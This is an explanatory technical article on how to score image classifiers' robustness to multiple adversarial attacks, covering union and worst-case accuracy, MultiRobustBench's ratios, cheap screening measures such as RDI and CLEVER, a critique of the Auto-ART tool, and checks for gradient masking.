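- Average accuracy is the mean of the model's accuracies under the separate attacks.
- Worst-attack accuracy is the lowest of those accuracies.
- Per-image worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. Union accuracy is this score.

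For any one table, the average is at least as high as the worst-attack score, which is at least as high as the per-image score. The three scores can still rank two models differently.

### One table, three scores

Suppose models A and B each face three attacks on six images. A tick marks a correct answer.

| Image | A, l-infinity | A, l1 | A, warping | B, l-infinity | B, l1 | B, warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
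| 1 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| 5 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 6 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Correct | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 77.8% | 72.2% |
| Worst attack | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Per-image worst case | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Model A has the higher average because it makes four errors in 18 tests, while Model B makes five. Model B does better under its worst attack because its errors are spread across the attacks. But those errors also fall on five different images, so Model B classifies only image 6 correctly under every attack, and Model A has the higher per-image score.

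Each score corresponds to a different attacker. The average corresponds to an attacker who picks an attack at random. The worst-attack score corresponds to one who knows which attack works best against the model but has to use it on every image. The per-image score corresponds to one who tries all three attacks on each image and keeps whichever works. A white-box attacker can do this privately before submitting anything, so the per-image score is the natural choice for a white-box threat model.

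Average accuracy can hide a network's weakness under a particular norm. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues compared networks trained with the AVG and MAX strategies. Averaged over the three norms, their accuracies were almost equal, at 54.8 and 55.2 percent. Under the worst norm they were 39.2 and 51.0 percent, and the per-image scores were 34.9 and 42.1 percent. A third network, trained against l2 alone, averaged 37.7 percent despite only 0.4 percent accuracy under l-infinity. Average and union accuracy can also rank methods differently. In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning experiment, E-AT beat MSD on average accuracy, 53.7 to 53.0 percent, but had marginally lower union accuracy.

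### A game between learner and attacker

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, set up a leaderboard for robustness to many attacks and based its scores on a formal game. An attack in this game is a function that takes an image, its label and a model h, and returns the allowed image with the highest loss. The same type of attack at two strengths counts as two attacks. The game has three steps:

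1. The environment fixes a set K of attacks that can occur at test time, a set K_learner of attacks that the learner may use, and a threshold γ.
2. The learner trains a model h, using the training data and only the attacks in K_learner.
3. The learner wins if err(h; K) / min err(h*; K) ≤ γ, where the minimum is over all models h* that the learner could have chosen. Otherwise the attacker wins.

For example, when γ = 1.2 and the best possible model has an error of 50 percent, the learner wins if its error is 60 percent or less.

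The error err(h; K) can be the expected error over a distribution of attacks or the error under the worst attack. It can also be a list with one error for each attack, in which case γ becomes a list of thresholds and the learner has to meet all of them.

The overlap between K and K_learner determines how hard the game is. If the sets are equal, the learner has full knowledge, as when MAX or MSD trains on the same three norms that the evaluator tests. If they overlap only partly, the learner has partial knowledge, and if they share nothing, it has none. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the most realistic case for image classification, because attackers can use both known attacks and ones that nobody has invented yet.

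### The competitiveness ratio

The competitiveness ratio, or CR, compares a model's accuracy with the best accuracy that any model could reach. The leaderboard makes this comparison separately for each attack P and combines the results in two ways:

CR_avg(h) = 100 × average over P in K of acc(h, P) / acc\*(P),

CR_worst(h) = 100 × minimum over P in K of acc(h, P) / acc\*(P).

Here acc(h, P) is the model's accuracy under P, and acc\*(P) is the highest accuracy a model can reach if it only has to resist P. Nobody knows that value, so Dai and colleagues train ResNet-18 networks directly against each attack and use their average accuracy over three runs in its place. A larger network may do better than these ResNet-18s, so a single ratio can exceed 100.

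Suppose a model has 40 percent accuracy under an l-infinity attack, where the specialist reaches 50 percent, and 10 percent accuracy under an elastic attack, where the specialist reaches 20 percent. The ratios are 80 and 50, so CR_avg is 65 and CR_worst is 50. The plain average of the model's two accuracies is 25 percent, and the minimum is 10 percent.

The division is meant to correct for the difficulty of the attacks. If one attack is so strong that even a model trained specifically against it can only guess, every model's union accuracy is low and mostly reflects that attack. The ratio instead measures how much of the achievable accuracy a model has reached. This helps in comparing training methods but is less useful for judging risk, because a model with a ratio of 100 may still fail on 80 percent of images. If an attack is hard because it destroys the content of the image, it would be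 better to weaken or drop it than to divide by a small number.

Kang and colleagues had already used a similar correction in 2019. For each attack, they divide the sum of a model's accuracies at six strengths by the sum of the specialists' accuracies at the same strengths. This gives the easier settings more influence. In the example above, the score would be 50/70, or 71, instead of 65. Dai and colleagues tried this form across all their attacks and got higher scores but the same top three models. They also tried dividing a model's lowest accuracy by the specialists' lowest accuracy, which kept the same three models at the top of the worst-case ranking but reversed their order.

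### The stability constant

The second measure, the stability constant or SC, is about sudden drops. A model trained against l2 perturbations of size 0.50 should not collapse at 0.51, or under an unfamiliar attack that is about as difficult. Dai and colleagues define the difficulty s(P) of an attack as the error of the ResNet-18 specialist trained against it. Then

SC(h) = max of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|,

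where P₁ is an attack in K_learner, P₂ is a different attack in K, and their difficulties are within α = 3 percentage points of each other. If the specialists' errors are 50 and 51 percent, and the model's accuracy is 60 percent under the first attack and 35 percent under the second, the pair gives 25/1 = 25. A lower SC is better.

The published constants are far larger than 25. For PAT, the training method based on perceptual distance, the SC is 5,823. Accuracy can change by at most 100 points, so this value requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by less than 0.02 points, or two images in the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set. Retraining the specialists would probably change their errors by more than that. The SC therefore depends heavily on which attacks happen to be almost equally difficult, and a high value doesn't mean that accuracy generally falls thousands of times faster than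 difficulty rises. Dai and colleagues also found that reducing α to 1 point changed the constant for only one model, as expected if the closest pairs determine it.

The constant also depends on K_learner. According to the leaderboard's website, MultiRobustBench, it should be compared only between defences trained on the same attacks. One network trained without adversarial examples has an SC of 1.75, because its K_learner contains only the no-attack condition.

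### Sixteen models against 180 attacks

Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 networks on nine types of attack: l1, l2, l-infinity, StAdv warping, elastic warping, ReColorAdv, two attacks on JPEG coefficients, and attacks limited by LPIPS distance. Each type had 20 strengths, making 180 attacks per network and 2,880 evaluations in total. The ratios also include unaltered images as one more condition. To save time, the norm-limited tests used only targeted APGD and FAB from AutoAttack. For each image, a binary search found the smallest strength that caused an error, which gave the result at all 20 strengths.

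The table lists the top three models in each ranking.

| Ranking | Training | No attack | CR | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1st | Three norms with learned noise, extra data | 88.87% | 67.76 | 1,901.25 |
| Average, 2nd | l2, with a million synthetic images | 91.79% | 65.44 | 457.71 |
| Average, 3rd | Three norms with learned noise | 81.45% | 63.54 | 1,494.00 |
| Worst case, 1st | PAT with a penalty on variation in outputs | 72.47% | 3.30 | 4,947.00 |
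| Worst case, 2nd | PAT | 71.58% | 3.04 | 5,823.00 |
| Worst case, 3rd | Ordinary training with penalties for sensitivity to random noise | 72.14% | 2.47 | 1.75 |

The three models with the best worst-case scores rank fourth to sixth by average score, and they have the lowest accuracy on unaltered images of all 16 models.

Whether a training method appears to help also depends on the score. Dai and colleagues trained more ResNets and found that adding a million synthetic images raised CR_avg under every kind of adversarial training they tried. CR_worst stayed about the same with PAT and l-infinity training, fell with l2 training, and rose with training on all three norms. With PAT, the extra images brought CR_avg to 69.14. They call this better than any model on the leaderboard, but it may not be, because they measured it with weaker norm-limited attacks. Larger networks, which usually help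 against attacks under a single norm, generally had lower ratios than ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

### What "worse than random guessing" means

The highest CR_worst is 3.30, and Dai and colleagues conclude that every model does worse than random guessing in the worst case. Since acc\*(P) is at most 100 percent, a ratio of 3.30 means that the best model's accuracy under at least one attack is 3.3 percent or lower. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a random guess is right 10 percent of the time, however the image is altered. A program that ignored the image and guessed would therefore have a CR_worst of at least 10, more than three times the best model's score.

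An untrained network more or less guesses, so it keeps about 10 percent accuracy under any attack. A trained network can score below chance because the attacker uses what the network has learned to push it towards a wrong answer. Dai and colleagues observed this in their l-infinity experiments, where CR_worst fell quickly over the first 50 epochs of training. A worst-case score is therefore meaningful only alongside the accuracy on unaltered images, where guessing also gets 10 percent.

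The result also depends on the attack strengths tested, many of which are well above the usual limits. The l-infinity strengths go up to 0.1, about 25 steps on the 256-level scale, while the usual limit is eight steps. Of the 20 strengths tested for each norm, 14 exceed the usual limit under l-infinity, 16 under l2 and 12 under l1. Several methods reach union accuracies above 40 percent on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't contradict the result, because those accuracies are for three norms at the usual limits.

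Dai and colleagues note in their conference slides that spatial attacks generally dominate the worst-case scores. The best CR_avg among the 16 models was 38.48 on elastic attacks alone and 50.35 on StAdv.

Dai and colleagues planned to add new defences, stronger attacks and other datasets. In December 2025, the website still covered only CIFAR-10 and the same nine attacks. It invited submissions but gave no date for its last update. The rankings are best read as a record of defences up to 2023.

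### The case for the average and for the worst case

One argument for averaging scores across attacks is that developers don't know which attacks their systems will face. Kaufmann and colleagues define robustness to unforeseen attacks as expected accuracy over a distribution of adversaries, and their UA2 score gives each of eight attacks the same weight. If different attackers use different methods and few of them study the model, an average estimates how often the model will be right.

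That estimate is only as accurate as the weights. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots from camera images and instructions, weights its types of disturbance equally to make comparisons reproducible. It cautions that a robot with frequent communication delays may need different priorities from one that works in poor visibility. When attacks are deliberate, the mixture can also change in response to the model, since attackers who learn that warping works will use more of it.

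The average is also less sensitive to a single unusual attack. If a faulty implementation turns every image grey, the worst-attack and per-image scores drop to about the level of guessing, while an average over nine attacks loses at most 11 percentage points. The average can also show progress when the minimum does not change. Four of the ten models that Kaufmann and colleagues list have 0.0 percent accuracy under at least one attack, but their averages range from 1.6 to 19.2 percent.

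The argument for scoring by the worst case is that an attacker can choose which attack to use. A model that resists eight attacks and fails completely under the ninth can average up to 89 percent, but it offers no protection against someone who can run the ninth. Training that neglects a weakness can also score well on an average. Jiang and Singh note that the AVG strategy usually gives good accuracy on unaltered images but suboptimal union accuracy. Maini and colleagues consider the union practical because it gives all the methods a single shared objective, whereas trade-offs between separate norms are hard to compare.

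For security, a worst-case score is more suitable than the average, and the per-image score is more suitable than CR_worst. CR_worst is a minimum over attacks, so it measures robustness only against an attacker who uses the same method at the same strength on every image. The average is more useful for tracking research, particularly while worst-case scores are close to zero.

### How the choice of attacks moves each score

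Adding an attack can never raise the two worst-case scores, but it can raise or lower the average. Adding a weak attack that never succeeds against models A and B would raise their averages to 83.3 and 79.2 percent, even though the models had not changed. Dai and colleagues exclude rotations and simple changes in hue, brightness and contrast from their rankings because these attacks are much weaker than StAdv and ReColorAdv.

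Near-duplicate attacks can reverse a ranking by average score. If the evaluator adds a second warping attack that succeeds on exactly the same images as the first, Model A's average falls to 70.8 percent and B's rises to 75.0 percent, so B takes the lead, while the worst-case scores stay the same. An equal-weight average over MultiRobustBench's nine attack types gives two ninths of the weight to JPEG attacks, two ninths to warping and one ninth to recolouring, although nobody has shown that attackers divide their efforts this way.

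The per-image score also depends on the number of attacks. If a model has 90 percent accuracy under each attack and its failures are independent across attacks, its per-image score is 73 percent with three attacks and 39 percent with nine. If every attack succeeds on the same images, the score is 90 percent in both cases. Per-image scores from benchmarks with different numbers of attacks are therefore not comparable, even when the accuracies under individual attacks are similar.

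The worst-attack score can depend on a single attack type. When Dai and colleagues trained PAT networks for longer, CR_avg generally rose while CR_worst fell. The elastic attack caused the fall, and the worst ratio improved for most other attack types. Without the elastic attack in the benchmark, longer training would have appeared to help in the worst case too.

The choice of strengths matters most for the average. Within one type of attack, the alterations allowed at a high strength normally include those allowed at lower strengths, so the per-image score depends only on the highest strength. The average depends on every strength tested, so an evaluator can raise it by adding low ones. Kang and colleagues tried to prevent this by matching difficulty across attacks. For each type, they measured the specialists' accuracy at a series of strengths, each double the last, and kept the six whose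 accuracies came closest to those for l-infinity. This makes the attacks similarly difficult for specialists with a chosen architecture, but it doesn't establish which strengths a real attacker would use.

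## Cheap screening before the full attack run

A full evaluation takes a lot of computation, most of it on images that resist attack. Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a WideResNet-28-10, which took 6,683 passes per image under a single norm. At that rate, testing three norms on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take about 200 million passes, before any semantic attacks, and comparing 50 training settings would take 10 billion. Evaluators therefore look for a screen, a first measurement that takes little computation, to choose which models or settings get the full attack run.

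### Class separation in feature space

The Robustness Difference Index, or RDI, measures how well a network separates the classes when nobody is attacking it. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, compute it as follows:

1. Pass the test images through the network and record an internal feature vector for each one.
2. Group the vectors by the class that the network predicts, and average each group to get a class centre.
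3. Compute IntraD, the average distance from the vectors to their own class centre.
4. Average the class centres to get an overall centre, and compute InterD, the average distance from the class centres to it.

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

The index lies between −1 and 1. If InterD is 10 and IntraD is 6, RDI is 0.4. The idea is that tight, well-separated clusters leave more room between an image and the nearest class boundary, so an attacker has to change the image more.

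Song and colleagues tested six or seven networks on each of five image datasets, and five more on a speech dataset. They give no correlation coefficient, but in their data RDI ranks the networks for every dataset in the same order as accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, RDI rises from 0.39 for a network with 8.9 percent accuracy under attack to 0.49 for one with 25.2 percent. Computing RDI took 4.43 seconds on average, a thirtieth of the 133.39 seconds for a PGD test of 10 to 40 steps.

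The perfect ranking is less impressive than it looks, because the CIFAR-10 attacks were weak. The l-infinity limit was 0.1, about three times the usual one, but PGD took only ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a value by at most 0.025 from its starting point. Square Attack had 200 queries, compared with 5,000 in AutoAttack. None of the ranked networks had adversarial training, and an undefended network normally keeps no accuracy even at the usual limit. The true robust accuracy of all six CIFAR-10 networks is therefore probably about zero, and RDI predicted how well they withstand weak attacks. Adversarial training raised the RDI of almost every image network, which is a more relevant result.

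RDI is also computed without a perturbation norm or budget, so it cannot be used to detect that a network resists l-infinity attacks but fails under l1 attacks.

ROBY (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) is an older measure based on the same idea. For each pair of classes, it adds the average distances within the two classes and subtracts the distance between their centres. It normalises these distances and averages over all pairs, so a lower value should mean a more robust network. (The paper's printed formula gives the within-class term the wrong sign, but its pseudocode is correct.) Across ten networks on each of three datasets, ROBY's correlation with the success rate of PGD was between 0.89 and 0.98. On CIFAR-10 it took 0.2 seconds, compared with 31.5 for PGD.

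Their results for adversarially trained networks are much less encouraging. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet101 had a ROBY value of 0.209, and adversarial training improved it only to 0.206. The other nine adversarially trained networks had values between 0.31 and 0.60. So ROBY would rank the undefended ResNet101 above nine defended networks.

Song and colleagues also found clear outliers when they computed ROBY themselves. On MNIST, the network with the second-highest accuracy under attack had the worst ROBY value. They attribute the outliers to the normalisation, which uses each network's own range of distances and so makes values hard to compare between networks.

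### Estimating a safe distance from sampled gradients

CLEVER estimates a distance in the image itself, under a chosen norm. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from a simple bound. Let c be the predicted class and z_c − z_j its lead over another class j. If that lead cannot fall faster than L_j per unit of perturbation, the prediction cannot change while

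‖δ‖ ≤ min over j ≠ c of (z_c(x) − z_j(x)) / L_j.

The steepest slope, L_j, is the largest gradient norm of the lead within a ball around the image. This is the l2 norm of the gradient for l2 perturbations and the l1 norm for l-infinity perturbations. If the lead is 2 and L_j is 4, every perturbation up to size 2/4 = 0.5 is safe.

The bound would be a certificate if L_j were exact, but that requires finding the largest gradient in the ball, which is impractical for a large network. CLEVER instead computes gradients at random points in the ball and estimates the maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values. The resulting lower bound is only an estimate, so it doesn't guarantee robustness. Weng and colleagues found that it agreed well with the perturbation sizes attacks needed, including on ImageNet networks.

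Gradient masking can make CLEVER overestimate robustness, as it does with PGD. Suppose the lead stays at 2 until the perturbation reaches 0.1, drops to −1 within a band 0.0001 wide, and is flat again after that. An attacker needs a perturbation of just over 0.1. Random points will usually miss the band, so every sampled gradient is zero, and so is the estimated slope. CLEVER then returns its maximum value, the radius of the ball. If that radius is 0.5, the estimate is about five times the true distance.

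Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the class probabilities of an earlier one, may be a real example of this. Weng and colleagues reported better CLEVER scores for distilled networks, although Carlini and Wagner had already shown in 2017 that distillation fails against optimisation-based attacks. The higher scores may still be correct, because a defence can fail at the usual limits on perturbation size and still force attackers to make slightly larger changes to the input.

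### Using a short attack to predict a longer one

A short attack is a more direct screen, but it can be badly misleading. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks with PGD under an l2 limit of 0.25. Of the images that a ViT-B/16 classified correctly without an attack, 60.1 percent survived 10 steps but only 8.4 percent survived 200. Another network, DINO ViT-S/16, lost just 2.0 points. ("Budget" in the paper's title means the number of attack steps, not the perturbation limit.)

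Their method extracts more from the 10-step attack than the survival rate. It records four numbers for each image: the lead M of the correct class over its nearest rival, the largest drop L in that lead that the gradient predicts within the limit, the actual drop D₁ after one full-size step, and the drop D₁₀ after the 10-step attack. From these it computes

- slack, λ = M / L
- shortfall, κ = (L − D₁) / L
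- drift, ρ = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L.

The image survives if λ + κ − 1 − ρ > 0, or equivalently if M > D₁₀. For example, with M = 3, L = 2, D₁ = 1 and D₁₀ = 2, the slack λ is 1.5, the shortfall κ is 0.5 and the drift ρ is 0.5, so the expression equals 0.5 and the image survives. Only the drift depends on the number of steps. If 200 steps produce a drop of 3.2, the drift rises to 1.1 and the image fails. A large drift after 10 steps means that the iterative search found a much larger drop than the single step did, and a longer search may well find an even larger one.

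Across the 42 networks, median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the accuracy lost between 10 and 200 steps. The 10-step survival rate had a correlation of −0.006 with that loss. The correlation for drift was similar under l-infinity (0.819) and on 11 further networks (0.882). The 0.811 estimate is uncertain because many of the networks belong to the same families. When Huang and colleagues resampled whole families, the 95 percent interval ran from 0.42 to 0.95.

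Drift was also tested as a predictor of failures at larger perturbation limits. In 50-step attacks on 40 of the networks, drift at one l2 limit was compared with the share of surviving images lost at a higher limit. The average rank correlation over ten pairs of limits was 0.62.

There is little evidence so far that the method works on the networks that robustness evaluations usually compare. The 42 networks had ordinary pretraining, and Huang and colleagues chose small limits so that enough images would survive the short attack. Their l-infinity limit was 0.375/255, less than a tenth of the usual ImageNet limit. They checked only four adversarially trained networks, and none lost any accuracy between 10 and 200 steps at the l2 limit, so there was nothing to rank.

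### Auto-ART's pipeline

*Auto-ART*, by Abhijit Talluri, combines a screen with the rest of an evaluation in one open-source program. A run has these stages:

1. Compute RDI on 500 images, along with FOSC, a gradient-based warning sign of masking.
2. If FOSC exceeds 0.1, flag the model's results as unreliable and change the priority of the attacks.
3. Attack the model under l1, l2, l-infinity, semantic and spatial perturbations, and record the average and worst results.
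4. Test added defences, and match the results to the requirements of standards and laws.
5. Write the report.
6. Pass or fail the model by comparing the results with preset thresholds. The sample configuration requires 40 percent robust accuracy and fails any model with a masking flag.

Talluri tested the program on ten defended CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. He reports that RDI's ranking agrees with AutoAttack's at a Kendall tau of 0.82, that screening is 30 times faster than AutoAttack, and that the masking check detects 92 percent of masked configurations.

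**Rank agreement.** Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs.

| Model | RDI | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang2023Better | 0.78 | 70.69% |
| Pang2022 | 0.76 | 71.07% |
| Gowal2021, larger | 0.72 | 66.10% |
| Rebuffi2021, larger | 0.68 | 66.56% |
| Gowal2020 | 0.65 | 65.87% |
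| Rebuffi2021, smaller | 0.63 | 64.58% |
| Gowal2021, smaller | 0.61 | 63.38% |
| Xu2023 | 0.59 | 63.89% |
| Sehwag2021 | 0.48 | 60.27% |
| Wong2020Fast | 0.34 | 43.21% |

Three of the 45 model pairs are in opposite orders, so tau is (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87. The reported 0.82 is an average over five random seeds, which may explain the difference. A bigger problem is that Talluri calibrated the RDI bands for "high", "moderate" and "low" robustness on these same ten models. The pool also contains no undefended networks, which a screen should at least be able to catch.

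Talluri's 92 percent figure for masking detection comes from detecting 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients, which he does not list. He chose the FOSC threshold to detect at least 92 percent of those same 12, so the result confirms only that the tuning worked. Even without tuning, 12 cases would leave the true rate between about 62 and 100 percent. The abstract describes the figure as the share of flagged configurations that really mask gradients, but calculating that share would require a count of false alarms.

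**Speed.** In one experiment, RDI takes about 12 seconds per model and full AutoAttack about 360, which gives the factor of 30. In the runtime table, AutoAttack takes 5,420 seconds on the largest model and RDI 11.8, a factor of about 460, yet the table lists the speed-up as 30.2. The complete pipeline takes 863 seconds on that model, but it saves time by running fewer and simpler attacks than AutoAttack. Talluri attributes the saving to running a targeted set of attacks on flagged models instead of an exhaustive search. But a model suspected of masking needs a wider range of attacks, so the pipeline should not save time by testing flagged models less thoroughly.

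The abstract presents 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the experiment puts that gap at 11.2 points. The 23.5 points are the drop from l-infinity to the worst norm, which is plausible but may well be too small. The only l1 attack is an elastic-net attack with limits of up to 10 instead of the customary 12, and Croce and Hein's l-infinity-trained network lost 40 points under l1. The worst case here is also the lowest accuracy under any one norm rather than union accuracy.

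### Three formulas that changed on the way

Auto-ART uses the names of three published measures but computes each one differently.

| Measure | Original | Auto-ART |
|---|---|---|
| RDI | Distance from each class centre to the overall centre, compared with the spread within classes | Distance between pairs of class centres, compared with the spread within classes; negative values become 0 |
| Competitiveness ratio | Accuracy under each attack, divided by the best achievable accuracy under that attack | Average accuracy over the norms, divided by the model's own best accuracy under one norm |
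| Stability constant | Largest change in accuracy relative to the change in difficulty, over pairs of similarly difficult attacks | Standard deviation of the model's accuracies |

Auto-ART's change to RDI raises the scores. Suppose three class centres form a triangle with sides of 6, and the vectors lie an average of 3 from their own class centre. Each class centre is 3.46 from the overall centre, so the original RDI is (3.46 − 3)/3.46 = 0.13. Auto-ART's version is (6 − 3)/6 = 0.5, which counts as moderate robustness.

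Converting published results to Auto-ART's scale suggests that the screen could rate a network with no robustness as moderately robust. If the ten class centres are evenly spaced, the distance between two centres is about 1.49 times the distance from each centre to the overall centre. On that assumption, the six undefended CIFAR-10 networks that Song and colleagues tested would score between 0.59 and 0.65. The best of them would be about level with Gowal2020, which has 65.87 percent robust accuracy. The conversion is rough because the two programs may read features from different layers.

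The other two changes reward a model for performing similarly under every norm, even if it performs badly. A classifier that gives the same answer for every CIFAR-10 image has 10 percent accuracy under every norm. Its Auto-ART competitiveness ratio is 1, the maximum, and its stability constant is 0, the best possible. If the best achievable accuracies under three norms were 50, 60 and 55 percent, the original version of the ratio would be about 18 out of 100 for this classifier. Auto-ART's ratio can also fall when a model improves. A model with accuracies of 40, 30 and 20 percent has a ratio of 0.75, but raising the 40 percent to 60 lowers the ratio to 0.61.

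### False passes and false alarms

In screening, a false alarm is a robust network sent on to the full attacks, and a false pass is a weak one that skips them. The margin-drop results show why false passes do more harm. Of the 42 networks, 17 lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 attack steps. Huang and colleagues counted how many of these 17 an evaluator would find by running the long attack only on the networks with the highest drift.

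| Networks given the long attack | Fragile networks found | False alarms | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| 15 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| 21 | 15 | 6 | 2 |

The long attack took 41 GPU-hours for all 42 networks, or about one hour each. Running it on 21 networks instead of 11 therefore takes about ten more GPU-hours, six of them on false alarms, and finds four more fragile networks. The long attack clears each false alarm, but a false pass goes uncorrected because nobody runs the attack that would reveal it. If the screen had passed ViT-B/16, its users would have expected about 600 of every 1,000 correctly classified images to survive an attack, but only 84 survive the long one.

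Evaluators can safely use a screen to choose the order in which models get the full attacks and which models get extra attacks. During development, they can also use it to choose which training settings to drop, at the risk of losing a good one. They should not pass a model based on a screen or report its accuracy on the screen as robust accuracy.

A short attack can be enough to reject a model, because accuracy under that attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If ten steps of PGD reduce accuracy to 12 percent, a model that needs 40 percent has failed. RDI and ROBY scores give no such bound, so a model with a low RDI or a high ROBY value, both of which are poor scores, still needs an attack before anyone rejects it.

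Evaluators who cannot run the full attacks on every model can run them on a random sample of those that pass the screen, to estimate how many weak models it misses. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if ten sampled models are all sound, as many as 26 percent of the rest could still be weak, at 95 percent confidence.

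## Checking for gradient masking

Gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are a poor guide for attacks, can make the measured robust accuracy far higher than the true value. Evaluators therefore need to check whether their attacks work on the network they are testing.

Gradient masking has been common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the perturbation limits in the original papers.

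### How gradients come to mislead

Athalye and colleagues describe three causes:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. If a defence rounds every colour value to one of a few levels, the output changes only in jumps, and the gradient between jumps is zero. Numerical instability can have the same effect.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or its input. A direction that raises the loss for one random draw may not raise it for the next.
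- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that runs a network many times and feeds each output back in. If each of 50 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left at the input. If each stage multiplies it by 1.5, it grows more than 600 million times.

A correct gradient can also lead an attack in the wrong direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem in the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The loss's gradient is the sum of two terms, one from each score, and one term can outweigh the other. Suppose an input is a single number, currently 0, that the attacker can change by up to 2 in either direction. At first, increasing it lowers the correct class's score by 3 per unit and the wrong class's score by 1, so the loss rises by 2 per unit and the attack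 moves to +2. But the correct class's score then levels off and stays above the wrong class's, so the attack fails. It would have succeeded near −2, where the wrong class's score climbs steeply and overtakes the correct class's.

To measure the conflict, Ma and colleagues take the input values at which the two terms have opposite signs and split them by which term is larger. They add up the size of the loss gradient over each group and divide the larger sum by the smaller. The ratio was far higher for some defended networks than for undefended ones, though it doesn't predict how much an attack overestimates robustness. Six of 17 defences lost more than 2 percent of their measured robustness when the attack began with one term at a time. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly softened labels, was a major cause. Ma and colleagues say the usual checks for masking do not detect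 this problem.

### Rounding to zero in ballot scanning

Gradient masking can arise even in models without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a scanned ballot is marked or blank. Their hypothetical attacker prints ballots with bubbles that look blank but count as votes. Even 90 percent robust accuracy may be too low for this task. In their example of a close race, 12 percent of voters leave the contest blank, and an attack that works one time in ten turns a two-point lead into a half-point defeat.

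In one test, PGD was run on 500 images of marked bubbles and 500 of blank ones against a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network trained on clear examples of both. The gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images.

The cause is rounding, which can erase the cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network. For one marked image, the two scores were 49.218 and −48.582, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic holds at full precision, about 10⁻³⁸, and it came out as zero. The correct class's probability rounded to 1, so the gradient was exactly zero. A similar image with scores of 18.516 and −18.059 had a wrong-class probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. PGD needs only the sign of the gradient, so even this small gradient gave it a direction.

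Random starting points do not reliably solve the problem, because the gradient can be zero again after the first step. Mahmood and colleagues instead used the numerator of the DLR loss, since the full loss needs at least three classes. The table gives robust accuracy under APGD with each loss. VGG-16 is a larger convolutional network, and Twins is a transformer.

| Network and training images | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
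|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | DLR numerator | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, borderline marks added | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | DLR numerator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, borderline marks added | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | DLR numerator | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
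| Twins, borderline marks added | Cross-entropy | 24.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | DLR numerator | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so true robust accuracy is zero. The first network still scored 100 percent under the cross-entropy attack. The second network's measured accuracy rose as the budget grew, although true robust accuracy cannot increase with the budget. Masking doesn't always inflate accuracy at the budget of interest, however. For the first network, attacks with both losses gave 100 percent accuracy at 8/255.

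Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, traces errors in computed gradients to rounding and to numbers too small to represent, and derives a scaling factor for the scores that minimises these errors. A quick check for them is to divide all scores by a constant and attack again. When Croce and Hein did this to a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero in almost every entry, PGD began to work and robust accuracy fell sharply.

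### Warning signs in attack results

Most checks compare two attacks when theory says which should do better.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack finds more adversarial examples than a gradient attack, the gradient attack is failing. This happened on the masked ResNet-18 that Melis and colleagues tested. RobustBench flags models on which the black-box Square attack beats the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) caution in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that this flag can miss flawed evaluations, because searching without gradients is harder. Masking may also weaken a gradient attack without making it worse than the black-box one.

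Transfer attacks give even weaker evidence about gradient masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that a spiking-network object detector, whose units communicate in pulses, does not mask its gradients, partly because white-box attacks affected it strongly while transfer attacks had almost no effect. But transfer attacks may fail because the substitute network is too different from the detector, and the study leaves attacks that query the detector to future work.

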